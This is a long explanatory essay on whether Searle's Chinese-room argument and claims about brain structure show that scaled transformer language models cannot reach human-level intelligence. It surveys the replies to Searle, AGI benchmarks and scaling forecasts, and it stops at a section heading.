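# Whether the Chinese-room and brain-structure arguments show that scaled transformers cannot reach human-level intelligence

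## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Since then, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means building bigger ones and training them on more data with more computing power. Some philosophers, neuroscientists, AI researchers and forecasters hold that scaling transformers cannot lead to human-level intelligence. They think human brains have something that transformers lack and that scaling will not supply.

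Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* quotes the critic Benjamin Riley, who holds that language models imitate communication and do not think, "no matter how many data centers we build". Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left Meta in 2025 to build a different kind of AI, expects language models to become more useful in many areas, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Wired reported the remark, and The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* repeats it.

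The dispute matters for forecasts because many of them extend past trends in computing power to predict that models will match people at some size. If the claim is right, scaling transformers will never produce human-level AI, and when it arrives depends on an invention we can't date from those trends. A lot of money is also at stake. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum describes unprecedented commercial investment, driven by a bet that superhuman AI could emerge from learning patterns in language at sufficient scale.

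### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each number points to a vector, a long list of values that encodes what the token might mean.

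The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In the attention layers, the model computes how relevant every earlier token is to each token and mixes in information from those earlier tokens in proportion. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related features. Feed-forward layers between the attention layers transform each vector separately. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability of e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

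A transformer uses the same number of layers for an easy token as for a hard one. But each new token becomes part of the next input, so a model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, does more computation before it answers and can use its earlier results.

Training has two stages, pretraining and then post-training. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement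 learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer.

The transformer suits scaling because it processes all the tokens of a training text at once. The recurrent networks that preceded it processed one word at a time, which made training slow, and compressed everything so far into a fixed-size summary, which lost detail. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to the regular fall in loss as parameters, data and computation grow. Keller and Eisenmann credit the most recent advances to new post-training methods as well as to size.

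### Human-level performance, understanding and consciousness

Human-level intelligence means performance at least as good as a capable person's across the range of human cognitive tasks. Many writers call a system at this level artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a test for it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They assess what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare the system in each with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

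*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and leaves out motor skills and economic value. It gives GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%, but both models score zero on long-term storage of new memories. The total can rise quickly while one component stays at zero, which is roughly what people would expect if they think transformers lack something necessary for human-level intelligence.

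*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to measuring intelligence this way because performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim chooses it. That is a reason for independent and varied tests. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) has a more fundamental disagreement, treating intelligence as a property of understanding and "only incidentally a matter of capability". The word can be used that way, but a machine could then do all the cognitive work that people do and still not count as intelligent. Forecasts about science, jobs or danger depend on whether the machine does that work.

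Suppose a man writes to a language model that he has spilled hot oil on his hand, and the model tells him to cool the burn under running water. Another writes that dry lime burned him, and the model tells him to brush the powder off first. If the model reliably gives good advice, in unusual cases as well as common ones, it has the capability to advise on burns. Whether it understands what a burn is depends partly on what "understanding" means, and Keller and Eisenmann note that the word has no agreed definition. On some accounts, any system that performs well enough understands, while others also require a suitable internal model, in this case perhaps of heat and skin. John Searle required still more, and his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language, has shaped the debate since 1980. Whether the model is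 conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all, is a separate question. One can consistently hold that it gives excellent advice, has a decent internal model of burns and feels nothing.

### The form of the arguments

Most arguments for the claim have the same shape. With X for the missing thing, they run:

1. Human brains have X.
2. Language models lack X.
3. Scaling will not supply X.
4. Nothing that lacks X can perform at human level.

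Therefore scaled transformers will not perform at human level.

Writers have proposed at least six things as X: understanding in Searle's sense; a connection between words and the things they stand for; living tissue; the structure of the brain, with its feedback connections and lifelong learning; a capacity for thought separate from language; and particular abilities, such as planning or learning from a few examples.

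The conclusion follows only if X means the same thing in all four premises, which is harder to ensure than it looks. For example, X could be understanding. If understanding consists of abilities, the fourth premise is close to true by definition, but the second has to be tested and may be true of some models and false of others. If understanding is something beyond any ability, no test can refute the second premise, but the fourth needs its own argument, because it is not obvious why a system's performance would require something that the performance does not reveal. If X is living tissue, nobody disputes the first three premises, and the argument depends on the fourth.

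LeCun's best-known version uses sensory experience as X. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which is close to 100 terabytes and nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which is also roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The figures support the third premise, since there is little more public text to be had. They give less support to the fourth, because the two totals are about equal and the child's advantage at four must therefore come from the kind of data rather than the amount. To support that, LeCun relies on a separate claim that text captures only a narrow and abstract slice of what people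 know about the physical world.

Critics can attack different premises. In the online exchange *My argument against AGI*, X is symbolic thought, the manipulation of symbols by rule. The critic attacks the second and third premises by asking why artificial networks should be unable to do what bundles of biological neurons evidently can, and the fourth by adding that symbolic thought is probably not necessary for AGI. The reply is that biological neurons differ from artificial ones in many well-documented ways. That is true, but a difference supports the argument only if it matters for symbolic thought.

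### Three strengths of "cannot"

The strongest claim is that no computer program could ever reach human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) defend it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. If they are right, neither better designs nor more chips will ever produce human-level intelligence on a computer.

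A slightly narrower claim covers every system that learns from data. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a proof that reaching AGI through machine learning is intractable, meaning that the computation needed would grow beyond what is feasible. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The informal argument is about how people behave in situations, but the proof allows any distribution of situations and behaviours that a fast program could generate. Even if no method can learn all such distributions efficiently, one might still learn the human distribution efficiently. The paper adds that this gap does not prove AGI is achievable.

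Others say only that no transformer could reach human-level intelligence, however it is trained. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport argued that models like GPT-4 cannot truly plan at any size because their design is static and feed-forward, without iteration. That description fits a single pass through the layers better than it fits a model that writes out steps and reads them back. Newport also says that other AI programs do simulate the future, and that researchers are combining them with language models. LeCun's position is similar. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that at a summit in February 2026 he recommended "world models", systems that predict the consequences of actions. People who hold this view should expect human-level AI if and when research on other designs succeeds.

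The most modest claim is that more data and computation alone will not produce human-level intelligence. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) calls AGI unlikely from scaling alone because people learn from a few examples and form compact abstractions, while language models store a vast collection of special cases. This seems to be the most common form of doubt among researchers. In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked at companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Their answers predate the models of 2026. A respondent could also agree with the majority and still expect a transformer trained in some new way to reach human level within a few years.

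Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, uses Lindy's Law to estimate how much longer human-level AI would take if it needed something new. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that the wait still to come is typically as long as the wait so far. In one common form, if the last advance of a given size came t years ago, the chance of another within x years is x/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, which gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which was then sixteen years old, the corresponding figures are sixteen years and about five. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but they illustrate that "language models are not enough" and "human-level AI is far off" are separate claims.

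Steven Byrnes, who believes that language models will fall short, agrees on this point. He writes in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that ten or twenty years is more than enough time for someone to invent and develop other techniques. In a note from June 2026 he also withdrew the word "plateau". Language models might keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter more, just as each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before but no version will take over the world. Only progress on the tasks that supposedly need X can therefore refute the claim, so a forecaster who relies on it should say in advance which tasks those are.

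### What counts as a scaled transformer

Today's leading models are no longer pretrained text predictors and nothing else, so it matters how far the phrase "scaled transformer" stretches.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters but not its design, so the result is still a transformer. Developers can scale this kind of training too. But an argument that assumes the model has learned only to predict the next word no longer applies after such training. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) accepts that models trained this way can reason to some degree. It bases its doubts instead on how differently they work from brains and on the errors they can make when a task changes in small ways that would not trouble a person.

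Tools and stored notes are a harder case, because they lie outside the network. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose the components, which may also be hard to separate. They admit that this resembles saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test of memory, since a system that looks up historical events online shows only that it can search. They therefore suggest giving the human participants the same tools. That seems right for a question about human-level performance, since people also work with notebooks and calculators. Whether to count tools and notes matters most when X is lasting memory. A network whose parameters never change after training may lack it, but the same network with a file of notes that it consults and updates may have enough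 of it for the task.

A model that turns images into tokens and processes them through the same kind of layers is still a transformer, so LeCun's argument about text does not apply to it as it stands. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) replies on the sceptics' behalf that even models which process images and video do not truly engage with their environment. Anyone who gives this reply needs a new defence of the fourth premise, because the missing ingredient is now action rather than sight.

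Some networks mix attention with other components. For example, some replace part of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary from token to token much as the older networks did. The objection that transformers lack recurrence may not apply to such a hybrid, but the objection that they lack living tissue still does. A hybrid can reasonably be called a scaled transformer as long as attention over tokens remains central and its gains come from more parameters, data or computation. A system that learns mainly by predicting the results of its own actions, the kind LeCun wants, would not be a scaled transformer, even if it contained transformer layers.

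## The Chinese room argument and the replies to it

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he leaves angrily without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it, but anyone who hears it assumes he did not. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

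Some researchers concluded that Schank's programs understood stories and explained how people understand them. The philosopher John Searle argued against both claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used the term strong AI for the view behind them, that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. He used Schank's programs as an example, but meant his argument to apply to any possible program.

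Searle tested a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. He imagines that he is locked in a room with a pile of Chinese texts, which he cannot read. People outside give him more Chinese, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. He acts as the computer, and the rules are its program. Unlike him, the people outside know that the texts are a restaurant script, a story and some questions about the story, and that he is handing back answers.

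In the room, Searle eventually follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that to people outside his Chinese answers look as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and those answers look equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about. Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks when he answers in Chinese, so Searle concludes that it does not understand its stories either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since his French is worse than his English and his German worse still, but he writes that the computer's understanding, like his car's, is zero.

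### The formal version

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument as a short deduction:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules apply to symbols by shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone is not sufficient for content.

Therefore running a program is not, by itself, sufficient for having a mind.

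The claim that programs are formal follows from the definition of a program. A rule for a Turing machine might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule is the same whether the digits stand for wages or chess pieces. The claim that minds have contents describes something familiar. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, the words that go through his head are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

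The Chinese room is meant to support the remaining claim, that form is not sufficient for content. The man in the room has all the form that a program could give him but none of the content. Searle also calls the claim a logical truth, which is a different kind of support. If the claim is true by definition, the thought experiment is unnecessary, and an opponent can reject the definition. If it depends on the thought experiment, it is only as secure as the judgement that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

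The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a narrower version that makes no general claim about form and content. In this version, if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it come to understand Chinese. But Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. The argument depends on what "system" refers to, and the best-known reply begins with that question.

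### The systems reply and the virtual mind

By 1948 Turing had written a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. The person does not need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols on the paper are moves. If the moves are good, something seems to be playing chess, but it is hard to say that the person is.

The systems reply holds that the whole system in the Chinese room understands Chinese. The man who handles the symbols is one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand anything. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) points out that a conclusion about the whole system does not follow from a premise about the man.

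Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system, which is now only a part of him. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

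The memorising answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of the person understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland rejects this assumption, pointing out that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although few of us could solve them ourselves. The stomach example is a less serious problem for the systems reply, because its defenders can require a system to do much more than take in input and produce output. For example, they can require it to answer open-ended questions about restaurants, which a stomach cannot do.

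Other critics grant that neither the man nor the room understands Chinese, but say that running the program may create a separate mind, which they call a virtual mind. Similarly, a games console can run one clever character and one stupid one, though the console itself is neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole supports this reply by imagining questions put to the room. If someone asks in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast, the answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also takes questions in Korean, the Korean answers might show different memories and deny all knowledge of Chinese. Whoever understands the questions, if anyone does, has beliefs and memories that the man doesn't share, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that nobody understands it.

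Opponents of the virtual-mind reply find it extravagant. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it very implausible that a person could produce an understanding by carrying out a procedure and yet not be conscious of that understanding. *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) contains two more objections. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who accepts Searle's argument, thinks that talk of virtual minds reads too much into the program and that symbols need a connection to real objects. (Searle had already denied that adding cameras and limbs would help.) The computer scientist Patrick Hayes rejects Searle's argument, but on the ground that a man who consciously follows rules is not really running the program. In his view, a real implementation has to be mindless. The philosopher Ned Block sees no reason for that restriction, and he seems right, since otherwise the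 same steps would stop being a computation as soon as someone understood the instructions.

The virtual-mind reply shows that "nothing here understands" does not follow from "the man does not understand", but it gives no reason to think that something does understand. To show that, its defenders need a theory on which the right organisation produces understanding. Searle, for his part, needs a reason to think that the man's point of view is the only one in the room. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the main replies dispute who understands without defining understanding. Searle can then reject every candidate as not real understanding.

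### The other-minds reply

The other-minds reply is that the evidence we use to judge whether people understand something should also count when it comes from a computer. A teacher judges that a pupil understands fractions from what the pupil says and does, and nobody has more direct access to another person's understanding. The reply is close to the position of Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a computer which can pass for a person in a typed conversation should count as intelligent.

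Searle answers this reply only briefly. He says the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He discusses evidence elsewhere in the paper, where he imagines a robot that behaves just like a person across a wide range of situations. He agrees that it would be rational to believe the robot had a mind until we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour, which in his view would cancel the evidence. We make no such discovery about other people, and we know that they are made of the same stuff as we are.

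The discovery should cancel the evidence only if a program cannot produce understanding, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of extraterrestrials who speak our language but do not share our biology. Most people would credit them with understanding without first examining their brains. If we would accept their conversation as good evidence of understanding, we need a reason to treat a computer's conversation differently, and Searle's only reason is that form is not sufficient for content.

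Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, presents three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. Someone convinced by Searle will reject the first claim. Rapaport also compares the low-level description of a language model as stringing together words according to their probabilities with the equally accurate description of a brain as firing neurons. Almost everyone agrees that firing neurons yields meaning. This does not prove that predicting words does too, but it means that describing a system's smallest steps is not enough to rule out understanding.

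The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words, and then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither statement is much evidence about whether the model understands, because it learned from human writing, in which people make both kinds of statement.

### The luminous room

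Scientific American published Searle's 1990 article alongside an opposing one, *Could a Machine Think?*, by the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990). They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they deny that this shows that form is insufficient for content, and they accuse him of assuming what he needs to prove.

To make the point, they construct a bad argument with the same structure. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have replied that electricity and magnetism are forces, while the essential property of light is luminance. Forces alone are not sufficient for luminance, so electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. As proof, the critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark.

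Maxwell was still right. The man's hand moves about 10^15 times too slowly, so the waves are too long and too weak for human eyes. Only research into electromagnetic waves and light, not the look of the room, could settle whether they were the same thing. Churchland and Churchland say the same is true of symbols and meaning, because we know so little about how meaning arises that our sense of what is inconceivable is weak evidence.

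Searle replies that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects for scientists to discover, while symbols as such have none, apart from leading to the next step of the program. Symbols also have no meaning of their own. The man in the room can decide that they stand for chess moves, and an onlooker can read them as predictions about the stock market. Searle allows that a computer's hardware has physical effects, and that these might conceivably include consciousness. But a defender of strong AI can't appeal to them, because strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant.

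This leaves out a view many of his critics hold. A running program, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process whose parts affect one another in a particular pattern, and many materials can have the same pattern. One can therefore hold that the pattern matters and the material does not, without believing that abstract symbols cause anything. This is the central idea of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do in a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

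The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because an interpretation of the symbols as chess has to keep working as new messages arrive, including messages nobody has thought of yet. The interpretation as Chinese conversation does keep working, while one that an onlooker invents after the fact almost certainly will not. Searle could still ask why the interpretation that works should be a meaning for the system and not only for us.

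So Searle's premise could be false even if the room seems to contain no understanding. The luminous room does not show that it is false, because nobody has yet matched the properties of symbol manipulation to those of meaning in detail, as physicists did for electromagnetic waves and light.

### Whether a learned network differs from a rulebook

The rulebook in the Chinese room could not be a phrasebook that lists a reply to every question, though many people picture it that way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of twenty tokens, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of the strings made sense, the book would be impossibly large. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) distinguishes this kind of rulebook, which stores a separate response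 for each situation, from a compact procedure that reuses a limited set of rules. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* adds that a Chinese questioner can ask about any arithmetic problem, so a rulebook that passes must contain a method for doing sums with arbitrary numbers.

None of this contradicts Searle, who allowed the man any program. But someone who imagines the man using a phrasebook, and concludes that nothing in the room understands, is judging a different system from the one in the argument.

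A neural network is even less like a phrasebook, because nobody writes its rules. Training sets its parameters, and researchers then have to find out what it has learned. Keller and Eisenmann report work that found artificial neurons that activate for specific concepts, and circuits in language models that support multi-step symbolic reasoning. Searle wrote that the Chinese-processing part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". A network with a component that responds to hamburgers, however the text describes them, has a more useful internal organisation than that. Functionalists and Searle disagree about whether this amounts to any understanding.

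Some philosophers thought the difference between symbolic programs and neural networks was decisive. Churchland and Churchland expected symbolic programs to fail, but for practical reasons. These programs were very slow at recognising objects, and the more knowledge they contained, the more trouble they had finding what was relevant. A network turns one pattern of activity into another, and manipulating symbols by rule is only one of the skills it might learn. They concluded that Searle's argument would not threaten networks even if it were sound. Andy Clark took a similar view in his 1991 book *Microcognition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong about networks. Clark held that brains can think because of their flexible fine structure, which rule-based programs lack, and that a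 functional description of a mind should therefore be as detailed as a description of a neural network.

Searle answers that a serial computer, which does one thing at a time, can compute anything a parallel network can. He argues that if a man who carries out the steps one by one does not understand Chinese, having many units work at once cannot produce understanding either. He also imagines a Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of part of a network. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it understands the language.

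Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They also calculate that a gym of people simulating a human brain would need at least 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If it were built, with every connection faithful to the brain, they think it would be natural to assume that it could think. Searle concedes that a system that large and complex might have mental features, but he denies that the computation would produce them.

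Searle seems to be right that the argument applies to neural networks. A transformer runs on digital chips, and the multiplications in its layers don't depend on meaning any more than a rule for matching squiggles does. If form is never sufficient for content, then the formal operations of a transformer aren't sufficient either. But his opponents have good reason to doubt how much we can learn about a network from the man's experience in the room, and a worked example strengthens that doubt.

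### Computing a transformer by hand

Suppose the rulebook is a transformer that uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Someone passes in the story of the burned hamburger, in Chinese, and asks whether the customer ate it. The man in the room looks up each token's number, copies out its vector and starts calculating the first layer.

Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires about 2 × 10^11 steps. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. If the man in the room does one step a second without stopping, he needs about 6,300 years for one token. If the story, the question and the answer come to 70 tokens, he needs about 440,000 years. If the model first writes a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, he needs another 6.3 million years.

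At 500 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, the parameters would fill 400,000 volumes, but the English instructions would be short. They would cover how to look up a vector, multiply, add, apply a few simple functions and choose a token from the final probabilities. They would contain nothing about hamburgers or Chinese grammar, and the same instructions would produce French if the volumes held different numbers. Everything specific to Chinese is in the numbers, which he sees one at a time.

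The man would say that he understands nothing whether or not the whole process understood Chinese, because all he does is multiply and add. His report is equally likely in either case, so it supports neither hypothesis. It seemed more informative in the original story, where one could imagine him taking in the whole rulebook and finding no meaning there.

Having the man memorise the system does not restore the evidence. He would have to hold 100 billion numbers in his head and work through them for thousands of years. We have never met anyone like that, so we have little basis for confidence about what his mind would contain. Searle can object that the English-speaking man would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger, which is probably true, but proponents of the virtual-mind reply already accept this.

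Some critics attribute the problem to the room's slowness. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that Searle has slowed the computation so much that we no longer recognise it as understanding, much as a man waving a magnet produces electromagnetic waves too slow for us to see as light. Daniel Dennett goes further and argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot look after itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees and holds that even extreme slowness does not rule out thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes all three positions. Dennett's and Maudlin's are easier to reconcile if we separate capability from understanding, since a room that needs 440,000 years to answer cannot help someone with a burned hand but might still understand what a burn is.

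The intuition does not come only from slowness. If eight billion people each did one step a second and could pass their results on instantly, they would finish a token in 25 seconds and the whole hamburger exchange in about half an hour. Many people would still deny that the crowd as a whole understood Chinese. In a story Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

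The arithmetic removes most of the support that the man's ignorance gave to the claim that form is not sufficient for content, though it does not show that a hand-computed transformer understands anything. Searle could still defend the claim as a logical truth, but he would need to persuade people who don't find it obvious without relying on the room.

### What follows if the argument succeeds

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound. If it is, it shows that running a program, no matter which one, is not enough by itself for understanding.

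Searle argues that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding, but he does not say that it prevents understanding. He says that brains run any number of programs and also think. A Chinese speaker could sit in the room, follow the same rules and understand the Chinese. Searle also did not claim that only living things can think. In 1990 he called it an open question whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials, perhaps silicon chips. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends him, stresses that he never ruled out conscious machines.

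So the argument alone does not show that a language model running on a computer understands nothing. That conclusion also requires the premise that the computer contributes nothing relevant beyond the program. Searle accepted this premise because he thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and no program can confer, but that claim needs its own defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt draw a related distinction. They accept that Searle refuted the thesis that a program which passes the Turing test must understand, but deny that his argument affects the thesis that someone could program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding.

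The Chinese room argument does not set a limit on performance. Searle stipulates that the man's answers match a native speaker's, and he writes that a system could duplicate a native speaker's input and output capabilities without understanding Chinese. If he is right, scaling a transformer will not produce understanding merely by producing a better program, but that program could still answer every question as well as a person would.

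## Whether a system without understanding must fall short in performance

Even if language models don't understand what they write, the Chinese room doesn't show that they will never perform at human level, because Searle supposes from the start that the man's answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. People who cite the story against language models often infer this limit on performance from the lack of understanding.

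Searle had to suppose that the room's answers were good, because a defender of strong AI could have blamed clumsy answers on the program and promised a better one. He makes the same supposition about other machines. Some of his opponents proposed a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse. He replies by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Correct Chinese answers come out at the end, and Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them.

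In the Chinese-room argument, Searle supposes that someone has written the program and doesn't say whether anyone will. He accepts weak AI, the use of computers to study the mind, but that doesn't commit him to predicting that computers will match people. His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus did argue for a limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus held in a 1965 report, and again in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life. Anyone who expects language models to fall short of human performance needs an argument for a limit of this kind.

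### A dilemma about the room

If a program that lacks understanding, in Searle's sense, could give the answers in his story, then giving them doesn't require understanding, and nobody can infer from a model's lack of understanding that it will fall short. Those answers could cover much of the intellectual work that people do at a desk, because a written conversation can be about law, mathematics, medical advice or the design of a bridge.

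If a system without understanding could not match human performance, the Chinese-room story describes something impossible. In 2001 Robert Damper called a program that could pass the Turing test science fiction, and asked what anyone could learn from such a fanciful idea. There might then be a limit on performance, but the story is no evidence for it, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the failures of real systems or a proof about what they can compute.

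Calling the room impossible also creates a problem for anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion. If only a system with understanding can answer as well as a native speaker, then any system that answers that well must understand. Conversation would then be a good test of understanding, which Searle denies. A critic therefore can't claim both that even a perfect chatbot would understand nothing and that lack of understanding must keep chatbots imperfect.

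A more careful critic can avoid the contradiction by saying that perfect answers without understanding might be conceivable even though nobody could build a machine that gave them. Similarly, a student could in principle pass every examination by guessing, yet we treat a pass as good evidence of knowledge. The critic's position is consistent, but it depends on a claim about which machines people can build, and a thought experiment about a man with a rulebook can't establish that claim.

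### The premise that would connect them

The forecast depends on the premise that understanding is causally necessary for good performance on tasks that nobody listed in advance. There is a reasonable case for this premise. A model that had learned only which words tend to follow which could repeat the usual advice about burns. But suppose a man has spilled a new industrial powder on his hand and has only its chemical data sheet. To see that water would make the injury worse, an adviser has to work out what the powder will do on wet skin. A model relying on word patterns alone would plausibly fail at some point in cases like this, which are common in ordinary work.

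Several critics hold something close to this view. Harnad questions whether a system could pass the Turing test without drawing on sensory and motor capacities. If his doubt is justified, a system that lacks those capacities will eventually fail the test. He treats whether the system has a mind as a separate question, since he also argues that a robot with sensors and limbs might still lack the feeling of understanding.

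The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's GPT-3 were not "remotely intelligent", that they only matched patterns in human language, and that what they wrote didn't mean anything. Philosophy Bear's *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment* quotes the passage and notes that Marcus, unlike Searle, does not rule out sentience for every AI. The linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, is also doubtful about what AI can do. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss an earlier conversation between the journalist Robert Wright and Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*. As Rozenshtein remembers it, Wright kept naming things that AI could do, and they kept answering that it did nothing helpful.

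The premise makes the question empirical, because these three claims can't all be true:

1. Human-level performance requires understanding.
2. Language models do not understand.
3. Language models perform at human level.

Critics who hold that models don't understand, and that human-level performance requires understanding, have to predict that models will keep failing somewhere. We can check that prediction. Wright's NonZero essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* describes a model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. A person who had grasped the first fact would normally be able to answer both questions, so this failure is some evidence for the critics. If such failures disappear as models improve, that counts against them. By June 2026, Wright could point to AI proofs of theorems that no human had managed to prove.

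A critic can fairly reply that the important failures lie elsewhere, if the critic says where. But a critic who responds to every success by deciding that the task never needed understanding has stopped making predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the limit of this position, in which machines use language as well as people in every context and still lack "real" understanding. Real understanding would then be undetectable and would make no difference to anything we use language for.

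### What the rulebook must contain

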